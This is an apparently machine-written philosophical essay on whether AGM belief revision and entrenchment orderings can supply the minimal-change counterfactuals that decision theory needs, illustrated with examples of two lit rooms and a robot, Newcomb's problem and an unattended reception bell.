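# Can formal belief revision theory supply the minimal-change counterfactuals that decision-making needs?

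## What a decision asks of a counterfactual

Belief revision theory is a branch of philosophical logic about how a rational agent should change its beliefs to accommodate a new one. Its guiding idea is minimal change, which means that the agent accepts the new belief, gives up whatever contradicts it, and otherwise keeps its other beliefs as intact as it can. The best-known version is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published its postulates in 1985. Counterfactuals are conditionals about what would be the case if something, usually something false, were true, such as "if I had dropped this vase, it would have broken". Philosophers explain these by minimal change too. To judge the sentence about the vase, we naturally picture the world much as it is, except that the vase falls. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, needs counterfactuals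 to compare acts, so it is natural to hope that belief revision theory, with its exact accounts of minimal change, can supply them.

Decisions need counterfactuals because choosing an option involves comparing it with others that won't be taken. Someone deciding whether to leave the office at four to miss the traffic has to consider what would happen if she left and what would happen if she stayed, though she will do only one. The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote that making a decision means considering "what would happen if one did something different from what one actually does". The economist Bonanno quotes him in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner’s Dilemma* and finds the same need in game theory. A standard model of a game lists the possible states of play and what each player does and believes in each state. By convention, every player is certain of her own move. Suppose a player has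 chosen move A, expects her opponent to play C, and so expects a payoff of 2. Whether A was rational depends on what she would have received from move B. But she plays A in every state she considers possible, so the model doesn't specify what her opponent would have done if she had played B.

In elementary logic, the material conditional "if I play B, I get x" means only "either I do not play B, or I get x". A player who is sure she will not play B must therefore accept it for every x, whether x is a fortune or a disaster, so it does not help her decide what to play.

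### A robot and two lights

*A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) gives an example that becomes a small decision problem when a few numbers are added. An agent stands outside two rooms, A and B, with no passage between them. Each room has a motion-activated light that stays on until someone turns it off by hand. The agent believes that the lights are either both on or both off. It then either receives a camera snapshot showing that B's light is on, or watches a robot enter B, where the robot's movement will turn the light on if it was off. The agent should conclude from the snapshot that A's light is also on, but it should conclude nothing new about A from watching the robot.

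This becomes a decision problem if "both on" and "both off" each have a probability of 0.5 and the agent controls the robot. Sending the robot into B guarantees that B's light is on but reduces the agent's payoff by 1. The agent receives 10 if A's light is on, and nothing for B's. Doing nothing therefore has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 = 5.

Sending the robot is a waste. It cannot enter room A, and B's switch is not connected to A's lamp, so A's light stays as it was. The agent still has an even chance of the 10 but has given up 1 to light room B, which earns it nothing. Its expected value is therefore 4 instead of 5. The belief that the lights match can make sending the robot look worthwhile. An agent that kept this belief while supposing that B's light was on would infer that A's light was on too, and would wrongly credit the robot with lighting room A.

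### Worlds, belief sets and closeness

Logicians describe such situations with possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be. Here two basic sentences are enough, *a* ("A's light is on") and *b* ("B's light is on"), and a world fixes for each of them whether it is true. That makes four worlds: both on, both off, only A on, only B on. A belief set is everything the agent believes, together with everything that follows logically from it. One can describe the same thing by the worlds it leaves open, which for this agent are "both on" and "both off". The agent believes a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every open world, so it believes that the lights match and has no belief either way about *a* or about *b*. (A fuller model would have a third basic sentence for the robot's going in. With *b* standing in for the act, four worlds will do.)

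Stalnaker (1968) linked belief to counterfactuals in *A Theory of Conditionals*. He started with a procedure for deciding whether to believe a conditional, developed from a remark of Frank Ramsey's: add the if-clause to your beliefs, adjust the others as far as consistency requires, and see whether the then-clause holds. He then replaced the stock of beliefs with a possible world. "If A, then B" is true when B is true in a world where A holds and which otherwise "differs minimally" from the actual one. A selection function takes a world and a proposition and returns the closest world where the proposition is true. Stalnaker put only a few constraints on this function. Unless the proposition is impossible, it must be true in the selected world; if it is already true in the starting world, the function must select that world; and the selections must fit into one consistent ordering by resemblance.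 David Lewis's later version allows several worlds to tie for closest.

As Stalnaker pointed out, these constraints leave an agent that believes the if-clause is false with more than one way to adjust its beliefs. In the two-room example, the agent starts from the world where both lights are off and looks for the closest world where *b* is true. A world where only B's light is on differs in one fact, while a world where both are on differs in two but lets the agent keep its belief that the lights match. Either could reasonably count as the smallest change. In *Four Approaches to Supposition*, Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022) distinguish a local sense of minimal change, in which the agent alters each open world separately, from a global sense, in which it keeps the overall structure of its belief set as similar as possible.

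"Other things being equal" also doesn't fully specify the counterfactual, because some of the other things have to change. The player in the earlier example chose A because she expected C. In the closest world where she plays B, either she still expects C and is no longer choosing rationally, or she is still rational and has a different expectation. Bonanno uses a case like this to show that we have to give up one background fact, her expectation or her rationality, and the idea of closeness doesn't determine which.

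### Two ways to suppose

To suppose something is to accept it for the sake of argument and adjust one's other opinions to fit. A pair of sentences that goes back to Ernest Adams (1970) illustrates two ways of doing this. Indicative supposition means supposing that something is in fact so, and judging as one would on learning it. If we suppose that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did, since somebody certainly shot him. Subjunctive supposition means supposing that something were made so, as if by a local miracle or an outside intervention, and judging how things would then be. If we suppose that Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, then, in the judgment of Eva and colleagues, Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed.

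Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, trace the difference between indicative and subjunctive supposition to the premises that remain available. Someone who supposes indicatively that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy keeps all her evidence that somebody did, because that evidence doesn't depend on the killer being Oswald. If she supposes it subjunctively, she has to set that evidence aside, start from how the world was before the shot, and work out what would have happened without Oswald's part in it. They are more cautious than Eva and colleagues about the result. They treat whether Kennedy would have survived as unsettled, because a second gunman, if one was waiting, would have killed him anyway.

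A recent paper puts numbers on the contrast. In Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, an office worker called Alice supposes that the fire alarm goes off. Fires have a probability of 0.005. If there is a fire the alarm goes off with probability 0.98, and if there is none, with probability 0.15. Alice's credences (her degrees of belief) then come out like this:

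| | Before supposing | Indicative | Subjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a fire | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| The building is hot | 0.055 | 0.08 | 0.055 |
| Her colleague Bob hears the alarm | 0.155 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Everyone evacuates | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If Alice supposes indicatively that the alarm goes off, the alarm is evidence of a fire, and the probability of a fire rises about sixfold. If she supposes it subjunctively, the alarm goes off as if through a malfunction, so her opinions about fire and heat stay the same and only her opinions about the alarm's consequences change. Grammar is at best a rough guide to which kind of supposition is meant. Gebharter and colleagues mention the remark that the King would have been in the castle if the flag had been up, which is subjunctive in form even though the flag is meant as a sign of the King's presence and not as a cause of it.

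The same split appears with future events. Bonanno's *Supposing versus learning* discusses an example of Stalnaker's in which someone believes that General Smith is a shrewd judge of character, that he sends only brave men into battle, and that Private Jones is a coward. She concludes that Jones will not go into battle, but believes that he would run away if he did. If she learned that the general had sent him, however, she would trust the general's judgment over her own and decide that Jones was brave. Stalnaker attributes this to two kinds of "if", one causal and one about how she would revise her beliefs. Bonanno thinks the distinction is between supposing and learning, because news that contradicts a belief calls for an explanation and a supposition doesn't. He adds that one can read the AGM postulates as rules for supposing, although most authors read them as rules for learning.

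Decision theorists disagree about which kind of supposition a choice calls for. Both camps rate an act by the same sum, which Elstein and Williams write in essentially this form:

value of A = Σ P_A(S) × u(A and S)

Here S runs over the possible states of the world, u is the utility of doing A in that state, and P_A(S) is the probability of S on the supposition that the agent does A. Evidential decision theorists suppose the act indicatively, and causal decision theorists suppose it subjunctively. The standard case on which they disagree is Newcomb's problem. An agent can open a closed box alone or open both it and a transparent box containing £100. A predictor with a seemingly faultless record has put £1000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would open only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would open both. On the indicative supposition that the agent opens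 only the closed box, it can expect about £1000, compared with about £100 on the supposition that it opens both. On a subjunctive supposition, the contents of the closed box are already fixed, so opening both boxes brings £100 more whatever the closed one holds.

Most philosophers side with the causal theory, according to Elstein and Williams. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow argues from the texts of the theory's founders that they all relied on counterfactuals. Even Brian Skyrms, who wanted to avoid unanalysed counterfactuals, accepted a counterfactual version of his own theory. James Joyce called decision making "an essentially subjunctive endeavor".

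The robot example avoids the dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists. The agent's decision to send the robot has nothing to do with how the lights stood beforehand, so it is no evidence about room A, and both sides can agree that sending the robot is a waste. Discovering that B's light is on, however, would be evidence about A. This is difficult for a formal theory because the same sentence, *b*, describes both the discovery and the result of the act, and to evaluate a decision we must treat *b* as something the agent brings about.

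### Five tests

An account of minimal change has to do the following if an agent is to choose by it.

1. The act holds after the change. An agent that supposes it lights room B must arrive at worlds where B's light is on. Critics have attacked the matching AGM postulate as too trusting, because an agent that learned in this way would believe whatever it heard. For suppositions the complaint lapses: as Bonanno observes, the postulate then amounts to "if *b* were the case, *b* would be the case".

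2. Whatever the act does not affect stays as it was. A's light must keep its probability of 0.5, just as Alice's subjunctive credence in a fire stays at 0.005.

3. The act's effects do change. A method that put the act in place and froze everything else would never light room A by mistake, but it would also leave Alice's colleagues at their desks with the alarm ringing. If a wire ran from B's switch to A's lamp, the supposition would have to light A as well, and the robot would be worth 10 − 1 = 9.

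4. The method gives an answer for acts the agent is sure it will not take. The answer has to discriminate between outcomes, too, which the material conditional fails to do.

5. The result can be weighed by probability and repeated over a sequence of acts. Gallow has an example of how the weighing can go wrong. Someone offers a bet on a coin toss that costs $100 and pays $1. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both untrue, both get probability zero, and a theory that weighs outcomes by the probability of such conditionals rates the bet at zero, no worse than declining it. As for sequences, a plan has several steps, so one supposition must leave the agent with something from which it can suppose the next act.

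Some philosophers would drop the test about acts the agent is sure it will not take, because they think a deliberating agent is never sure. Isaac Levi's slogan for this is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, uses this idea to defend the claim in his title. His example is a man in a hotel shower with two taps who wants hot water. If the man regards both acts as possible, his open worlds include one where he turns the left tap and one where he turns the right. "If I turn the left tap, I get hot water" then constrains what he believes even as a material conditional, so the model does not need closeness between worlds. Bonanno accepts the drawback that an agent in this position cannot know that its coming choice will be rational. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, rejects Levi's premise. He replies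 that agents can hold beliefs about their own acts while they deliberate, and that Levi's argument to the contrary rests on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

The test is worth keeping even if Levi is right. An agent that has made up its mind may still ask whether it chose well, even though it is now sure that it will not take the alternative. English has a conditional for such questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "if Bob had danced" makes sense even after someone has said that Bob never danced, whereas "if Bob danced" sounds wrong. Levi also applies his thesis only to the choice at hand and lets agents assign probabilities to their later choices. The economist Itzhak Gilboa allows this too, and gives the example of a person who is quite sure that he will not decide to jump out of the window tomorrow. Presumably he is sure because of what he believes would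 happen if he jumped.

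## AGM revision when the act is compatible with what the agent believes

AGM combined Alchourrón and Makinson's work on how legal codes change with Gärdenfors's work on the link between belief change and conditional sentences. The three published their joint paper in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), their model and its offshoots still form the core of the field, and *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) calls it the dominant approach. AGM is easiest to apply to a decision when the agent has not made up its mind. Such an agent believes neither that it will act nor that it won't, so the act contradicts nothing it believes.

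### The eight postulates

Let K be the agent's belief set, p the input, and K ∗ p what the agent believes after revising by p. The postulates also use a cruder operation called expansion, written K + p, in which the agent adds p to K, draws every conclusion that follows from the two together, and removes nothing. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∈ means "is in", ∉ means "is not in", and ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Any way of changing beliefs that meets all eight AGM postulates counts as revision, so the postulates don't give a recipe for computing K ∗ p.

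| Postulate | Formally | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p contains all its own consequences | The agent believes whatever follows from its new beliefs. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent accepts the input. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds nothing that goes beyond its old beliefs and the input taken together. |
| Preservation | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ⊆ K ∗ p | If the input is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent keeps all of them. |
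| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent unless p is a contradiction | The agent does not end up contradicting itself. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the input makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Revising by two things at once yields nothing beyond revising by the first and simply adding the second. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If the second thing is consistent with the result of the first, revising by both at once yields everything that adding it would. |

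Only Inclusion and Preservation, among the first six AGM postulates, tie the new beliefs to the old ones, and the last two postulates extend this pair to conjunctive inputs. Eva and colleagues describe Inclusion and Preservation as bounds. Inclusion allows the agent to accept at most what K and p jointly imply. Preservation requires the agent to keep everything in K, provided p doesn't contradict K.

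### When nothing has to go

If p is consistent with K, the two bounds meet. By Preservation, K ∗ p contains all of K. By Success it contains p, and by Closure it contains everything that follows from the two together, which is K + p. By Inclusion it contains nothing else. So K ∗ p = K + p, and the agent simply adds the input and draws the consequences. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this equation as a postulate in its own right, under the name Vacuity, where other authors have Preservation.)

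In terms of possible worlds, the agent rules out the worlds it had left open where p is false and keeps the rest. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) applies this to a chemist's litmus test. It derives from Inclusion and Preservation that once the litmus paper has turned red, every AGM operator must return the same set of worlds, those the agent had left open in which the litmus paper is red.

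In the two-room example, the agent considers two worlds possible, "both on" and "both off", and asks what would happen if it had the robot turn on B's light. "B's light is on" is true only in "both on", so the agent rules out "both off" and concludes that A's light is on too. That conclusion would follow if a camera snapshot had shown B's light on, but it does not follow when the robot turns the light on. The agent therefore values sending the robot at 10 − 1 = 9 instead of the true value of 4, and ranks it above doing nothing, which is worth 5.

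The agent would give up anything up to 5 for a trip that does nothing for it. It would also turn down real gains. Suppose the robot could switch B's light off instead, and that this saved 1 in electricity. Revising by "B's light is off" leaves only the world "both off", so the agent values the act at 0 + 1 = 1 and refuses, although the act would actually have been worth 5 + 1 = 6.

Bonanno, who devised the example, also models it with a selection function, which shows where the inference comes from. Either "only B on" or "both on" could count as the closest world to "both off". Preservation requires "both on", because the agent already considered it possible. This rule, which Bonanno calls Doxastic Priority ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"), ranks worlds that the agent considers possible ahead of all others. Closeness therefore depends on the agent's beliefs, not on how the rooms were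 built.

### Why a better ordering does not help

An AGM agent has a belief set and an ordering, either of its beliefs by how reluctantly it would give them up or of worlds by how plausible it finds them. A more sensible ordering would not have prevented its mistake about the robot.

The ordering makes no difference here, because the agent never consults it. In the standard construction, to revise by p, the agent first withdraws ¬p and then adds p. The ordering determines what else the agent must give up when it withdraws ¬p. But the agent in the corridor does not believe that B's light is off, so it has nothing to withdraw. Adam Grove's version, which arranges worlds in concentric spheres around those compatible with the agent's beliefs, gives the same result. Revision selects the worlds where p is true from the smallest sphere that contains any, which here is the innermost one. Two agents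 with the same beliefs and opposite orderings will therefore both credit the robot with lighting room A.

Giving the agent more information doesn't help either. Suppose it also believes that no wire connects the rooms and that the robot cannot enter room A. Adding these beliefs to K removes nothing from K + p, so "the lights match" and "B's light is on" still imply "A's light is on". AGM therefore gives 9 whether or not a wire connects the rooms, but 9 is right only if one does.

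More generally, a sentence q follows from K and p exactly when K contains the material conditional, "either not p, or q". So when an act is open, the agent accepts AGM's "if p, then q" exactly when it accepts the material conditional. *Supposing and learning* (Bonanno 2026) translates the postulates into principles about believing conditionals, and its versions of Inclusion and Preservation together amount to this. For an undecided agent, then, the theory of minimal change adds nothing to elementary logic. That did no harm to the man in the hotel shower, because his material conditionals recorded what each tap does. But "If B's light is on, A's is on" only summarises what the agent has ruled out.

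Preservation can seem too strict, because people hold many beliefs without being certain of them, and a supposition can count against such a belief without contradicting it. Eva and colleagues consider agents that believe whatever has at least a certain threshold probability, and that suppose p by conditioning their probabilities on p. These agents always satisfy Inclusion but can violate Preservation. Shear and Fitelson had shown that if the agent's beliefs are consistent and closed under logic, a violation requires a threshold above about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. Preservation also holds when belief requires full certainty.

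Relaxing the postulate in this way barely changes how much the agent values the robot's trip. Suppose the agent is only 90% sure that the lights match, with probabilities of 0.45 for "both on", 0.45 for "both off" and 0.05 for each of the mixed worlds. B's light is on with probability 0.5, and both lights are on with probability 0.45, so the probability that A's light is on given that B's is on is 0.9. The agent therefore values the trip at 9 − 1 = 8. The problem is that the agent treats the effect of an act as evidence about A's light, which it can do without being certain that the lights match.

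Preservation causes a different difficulty when the agent already believes that it has acted. Revising by something one already believes changes nothing, since K + p is then K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts Levi's example of someone who believes that a coin was tossed and landed heads, and who wants to consider whether it would have landed heads supposing it had been tossed. After an AGM revision by "the coin was tossed", she still believes it landed heads, so she would rate a bet on heads as good even if she had made it at terrible odds.

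She could try withdrawing her belief that the coin was tossed and then restoring it. But under Recovery, one of AGM's rules for withdrawing beliefs, restoring a belief also restores everything lost with it, including here the belief that the coin landed heads. The encyclopedia's solution is to use a belief base, a list of beliefs held in their own right and not closed under logic. Because "it landed heads" implies "it was tossed", withdrawing the second removes the first, and restoring the second does not bring the first back. This solves the coin case but not the two-rooms case, where the agent has no belief about B's light to withdraw.

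### The book and the magazine

Eva and colleagues use an example that goes back to Matthew Ginsberg (1986), in a version by Pavlos Peppas (2008). Philippa looks through a door into a badly lit room. She can tell that a book and a magazine are inside, one on the table and the other on the floor, but not which is which. She considers what would be true if the book were on the floor. If some small miracle put it there, the magazine would stay where it was, so she should remain undecided about the magazine. But "the book is on the floor" is consistent with everything she believes, so by Preservation she keeps the belief that exactly one item is on the floor and concludes that the magazine is on the table. Eva and colleagues call this "clearly the wrong result" for a subjunctive supposition.

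*Compositional Belief Update* (2014) has the version that Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon used, in which someone orders a robot to put the book on the floor. This makes it easy to follow each open world separately. If the book is on the floor already, the robot has nothing to do and the magazine stays on the table. If the magazine is on the floor, the robot puts the book down too, and both end up there. A revising agent discards the second possibility, although nothing about giving an order suggests that the book was on the floor to begin with. (Katsuno–Mendelzon update, the rival operation, keeps both.)

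The connecting belief here is "exactly one", where in the two rooms it was "both or neither", and the mistake runs in the opposite direction. Putting a book down now seems to guarantee that a magazine is up on the table. Whenever an agent is unsure about two facts, believes something that connects them, and considers an act that would bring about one of them, revision also settles the other. This combination is not rare, because people mostly deliberate about acts they still consider possible, in surroundings they know only partly.

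### Sentences with dates

Friedman and Halpern argue in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* that revision requires the truth of sentences to stay the same, even if the world changes. They therefore think it is misleading to explain these failures, as is usually done, by saying that revision is for learning about an unchanging world while the robot changes the world. The sentence "the block is on the table" can be true now and false in a minute, but its truth is fixed once it specifies a time, as in "at time 0 the block is on the table". They take a model of a changing world that fits the Katsuno–Mendelzon postulates and replace every sentence p with a family of sentences, "p is true at time m", one for each time. The new model describes the same process and comes very close to satisfying AGM. It lacks only a complete ranking of possibilities by plausibility, which some variants of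 AGM don't require.

Lang's *Belief Update Revisited* gives an example of revision with dated sentences. On Monday Alice heads the computer science lab and Bob heads the math lab, and heads of labs tend to keep their posts. I therefore believe that both will still be in post on Tuesday and Wednesday. On Tuesday I learn that one of them has resigned, but not which. This contradicts my beliefs, and after a minimal revision I believe that both were in post on Monday and exactly one is from Tuesday on. On Wednesday I learn that Charles is now head of the math lab, so Bob is not. This is consistent with my revised beliefs, so I add it to them and conclude that Bob resigned and Alice still heads her lab.

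This is good reasoning about a world that has changed twice, so the reply succeeds against the claim that revision can only handle a static world. But it doesn't show that dates stop an act from counting as evidence. Suppose a dean who has heard Tuesday's news is considering putting Charles in charge of the math lab, whoever resigned. If she revises with "Bob is not head on Wednesday", she will reason just as I did and conclude that Alice is still in post. But Alice may be the one who resigned, in which case the dean's decision removes Bob as well and the computer science lab has no head.

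Lang distinguishes observations from the effects of acts by what each may rule out. An observation on Wednesday rules out some states of affairs on Wednesday and, because the agent believes that things persist, some on Tuesday too. The effect of an act should not rule out earlier states in this way. Revision treats both kinds of input alike, even when they are dated.

AGM revision handles the robot example correctly if the agent has separate sentences for the lights before the trip, the lights after it, and the trip itself. Suppose the agent believes that the lights match beforehand, that A's light will stay as it is, and that B's light will be on afterwards if the robot goes in and unchanged if it doesn't. Revising by "the robot goes in" then leaves two worlds, one where both lights were on all along and one where both were off and only B's came on. A's light still has an even chance of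 being on, and the trip is worth 4. If the agent believes instead that a wire will make A's light come on when the robot goes in, revision correctly gives 9.

This result depended not only on the dates but also on the modeler, who had to give the act its own sentence and write its effects, and their limits, into the agent's beliefs. Revision then added one sentence and drew the consequences. All the knowledge about what the robot can and cannot influence came from outside the theory of minimal change.

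Even with a date on every sentence and a separate sentence for the act, this description fails when the agent believes that its act is correlated with some earlier fact, as in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent is convinced that the predictor was right, so it believes that the closed box was full this morning if and only if it opens only that box this afternoon. Revising by "I open only the closed box" still yields "the box was full this morning", so AGM arrives at the same £1000 and £100 as indicative supposition. Dates keep an act from being confused with its effects, but they don't stop the agent from treating the act as evidence about the past.

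### Which kind of supposing?

Isaac Levi severely criticized AGM as a theory of learning, but in 1996 he described it more favorably as a contribution to "an account of reasoning for the sake of the argument". Bonanno has since developed the case for this reading, concentrating on Inclusion and Preservation, the two postulates that cause the trouble in the two rooms.

Bonanno's example is a neighbour's shrimp-and-lobster party. The narrator knows that Steve went and believes, though not strongly, that Steve is allergic to shellfish. He has no idea whether Steve ate anything. On the supposition that Steve ate, he believes that Steve got sick, as Preservation requires. But if he learned that Steve ate, he might well decide that Steve isn't allergic after all. So for learning, Bonanno replaces Preservation with a weaker postulate, which lets the narrator suspend judgment about whether Steve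 got sick but doesn't let him conclude that Steve stayed well. Bonanno also cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2012) in which supposing something affected people's probability judgments less than learning it did.

Friedman and Halpern have another reason to doubt that AGM describes learning in general, which is that AGM assumes an observation carries no information beyond its own truth. Someone trekking in Nepal who sees on television that it is raining in Boston also learns that cable television is available there in Nepal. Supposing that it is raining in Boston provides no such extra information, because the trekker can suppose it without receiving any report.

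This is a fair defence of the postulates, but it doesn't make them suitable for choosing acts. The narrator who supposes that Steve ate keeps his belief in the allergy, which seems right for a decision because that belief is about what food does to Steve. But Preservation protects beliefs that merely connect facts just as firmly, so the agent also keeps "the lights match". Revising by b gives the same result whether b is called a supposition or a piece of news.

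When the act is compatible with the agent's beliefs, AGM revision seems to model indicative supposition. If someone believes that Kennedy was shot but has no opinion about Oswald, revising by "Oswald didn't shoot him" leads her to believe that someone else did, which matches the indicative conditional. Bonanno compares Doxastic Priority to Stalnaker's principle that an indicative conditional should, where possible, select a world that the conversation hasn't ruled out. He also finds the indicative form more natural when the agent considers the if-clause possible. Eva and colleagues classify AGM as a theory of indicative supposition.

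Their account ties indicative supposition to learning, which Bonanno wants to separate. The disagreement matters less than it may seem for a choice between acts, because on either account an agent that supposes B's light is on will infer that A's is on too. Bonanno says it is an open question how supposing and learning differ in decision making.

An evidential decision theorist can accept this kind of supposition and still keep the robot at home. She would say the agent should have supposed that it sends the robot, not that B's light is on. With dated sentences, supposing that it sends the robot gives 4. In Newcomb's problem she would accept AGM's figures, while a causal decision theorist has to reject this kind of supposition. Preservation guides neither of them once the agent is sure it will not act, because the postulate applies only to inputs that the agent's beliefs leave open.

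## Entrenchment orderings when the agent is sure it will not act

An agent that has decided against an act believes that it won't perform it, so to suppose the act it has to give up some of its beliefs. Take someone who believes that she won't press a button and that a bell will stay silent. She also believes "if I press, the bell rings" and "if I press, the bell stays silent", because as material conditionals both follow from "I won't press". Once she supposes that she presses, she can't consistently keep both. AGM leaves the choice to her ordering of beliefs or worlds, so that ordering determines what she concludes would happen if she pressed.

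### Ordering beliefs by entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposed ordering beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, which is roughly how reluctantly the agent would give them up, and developed the idea with Makinson in 1988. Here p ≤ q means that p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q means that p is less entrenched than q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five conditions on the ordering.

| Condition | Formally | In plain words |
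|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r | Comparisons chain together. |
| Dominance | If p entails q, then p ≤ q | A belief is never harder to give up than something that follows from it. |
| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q) | "p and q" is at least as hard to give up as one of its halves. |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, p ∉ K exactly when p ≤ q for every q | Sentences the agent does not believe come last. |
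| Maximality | If q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth | Only logical truths come first. |

Dominance ranks a logically stronger belief no higher than the weaker beliefs it entails. This can look backwards, but if p entails q, an agent that gives up q must also give up p, or q would follow again. Together with Conjunctiveness, Dominance makes a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct.

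Peppas and Williams (1995), in *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change*, state the rule that turns such an ordering into a revision. Provided p is not a contradiction, the agent believes q after revising by p exactly when ¬p < (p → q), where → is the material conditional. The rule becomes easier to read once we notice that ¬p is logically equivalent to the conjunction of p → q and p → ¬q. It is therefore exactly as entrenched as the weaker of these two conditionals, and p → q can beat it only if p → ¬q is the weaker one. So:

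q ∈ K ∗ p exactly when (p → ¬q) < (p → q)

An agent that is sure of ¬p believes both conditionals. To accept p, it drops the less entrenched one and draws the conclusion of the other. If they are equally entrenched it drops both, and has no opinion about q. (If the agent has not ruled p out, it believes at most one of the conditionals, and the rule reduces to asking whether it believes p → q.)

### Grove's spheres

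Grove's spheres order worlds instead of sentences. The outermost sphere contains every world, and for any sentence that is true somewhere, there must be a smallest sphere containing a world where it is true. An agent that has ruled p out revises by moving outward from the worlds it has left open to the nearest worlds where p is true, and believes whatever is true in all of them.

Peppas and Williams give the exact translation between the two orderings. A belief is more entrenched the farther away the nearest world where it is false. Under the rule above, the agent therefore accepts q, on the supposition that p, when the nearest world where p and q are both true is closer than any world where p is true and q is false.

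Lewis stated the truth condition for counterfactuals in almost the same words, and he also used spheres. But his spheres surround a single world and rank others by their similarity to it, while Grove's surround all the worlds that the agent's beliefs leave open. Schulte (2002), in *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence*, interprets Grove's ranking as something like the plausibility the agent assigns to each world. The question for decision theory is whether plausibility, or firmness of belief, can replace similarity in evaluating counterfactuals.

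### The button

An agent stands at an unattended reception desk with a button on it. It is sure that it won't press the button and that the bell will stay silent. If the bell rang, someone would come to help, which is worth 10 to the agent, and pressing costs 1. Two basic sentences, "the agent presses" and "the bell rings", give four worlds. Here are two ways to rank them, with 0 for the innermost sphere:

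| World | Live-button ordering | Dead-button ordering |
|---|---|---|
| No press, bell silent | 0 | 0 |
| Press, bell rings | 1 | 2 |
| Press, bell silent | 2 | 1 |
| No press, bell rings | 3 | 3 |

The belief set is the same in both columns, since the agent considers only "no press, bell silent" possible. With the live-button ordering, the bell rings in the nearest world where the agent presses, so pressing looks worth 10 − 1 = 9. With the dead-button ordering, the bell stays silent in that world, so pressing looks worth −1. Doing nothing is worth 0. So not pressing is a large mistake under the first ordering and sensible under the second, even though the agent's beliefs are the same.

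The postulates don't determine which ordering the agent should have. Grove proved that every system of spheres yields a revision that satisfies all eight, and that every revision that satisfies them comes from some system of spheres. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved the same for entrenchment. Both columns are therefore rational by AGM's standards, and so is a third ordering that ranks all three outer worlds equally. This third ordering leaves the agent with no opinion about the bell and no way to value the press. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott calls this kind of revision "amnesic", because the agent retains only the input and its logical consequences.

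In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, the two orderings both seem reasonable. Abe and Bob believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. When they hear that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote in favour, but Bob now expects her not to. They started with the same beliefs, but Abe gave priority to "Smith will vote for it" and Bob to "Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it". A natural explanation is that Abe thinks Smith is independent and Bob thinks she is loyal. If so, their orderings contain just the information a party leader would need when considering whether to withdraw support. But the five conditions don't require an ordering to contain that information, and *Belief Revision* mentions that such orderings could also be taken to reflect personal preferences.

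One response is to treat revision as a relation, as Lindström and Rabinowicz do, which allows several equally reasonable ways to revise the same beliefs by the same input. That is a sensible description of Abe and Bob. But the agent at the desk would then value the press at both 9 and −1, with the value of doing nothing between the two.

### Firmness is not dependence

By Rott's test, one belief is more entrenched than another if the agent would keep the first and give up the second "after learning (or hypothetically assuming)" that they are not both true. The parenthesis matters here because the test can give different results for learning and assuming.

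Suppose the agent did not press the button and then sat in a quiet room and heard no bell. It has excellent evidence for the silence, but its evidence for the law "whenever someone presses the button, the bell rings" is a faded label on the desk. So the silence is more entrenched than the law, as in the dead-button ordering, where the nearest world without silence has rank 2 and the nearest world that breaks the law has rank 1. When the agent asks what would have happened if it had pressed the button, revision keeps the silence and drops the law. The agent concludes that the button doesn't work and that it was right not to press.

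This would be good reasoning if the agent had learned that its sleeve had in fact pressed the button, because a press followed by silence is evidence that the button is broken. But the agent is asking about a press that didn't happen. A working button that nobody presses is silent too, so the silence is no evidence against the label. As Elstein and Williams said of the Kennedy case, someone supposing subjunctively has to set aside evidence about what happened afterwards. An entrenchment ordering gives that evidence weight instead, so the more carefully the agent listened, the more firmly it believes there was silence, and the less effect it thinks pressing would have had.

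The agent needs to know that the bell's silence depended on the button not being pressed. This is a fact about how the button and bell are connected, and it can hold whether the agent is nearly certain of the silence or only fairly confident.

Ranking by plausibility is right for some questions. Schulte describes an example that Stalnaker discusses in game theory. Player 1 believes that player 2 is rational and will make a certain move. If player 2 does something else, player 1 has to decide whether it was a slip or player 2 was irrational all along. A natural principle is to treat the slip as more plausible. Player 1 is interpreting a surprising observation, and Grove's model suits that task best. It doesn't follow that player 2 can use the same ranking to work out what would happen if they made the surprising move.

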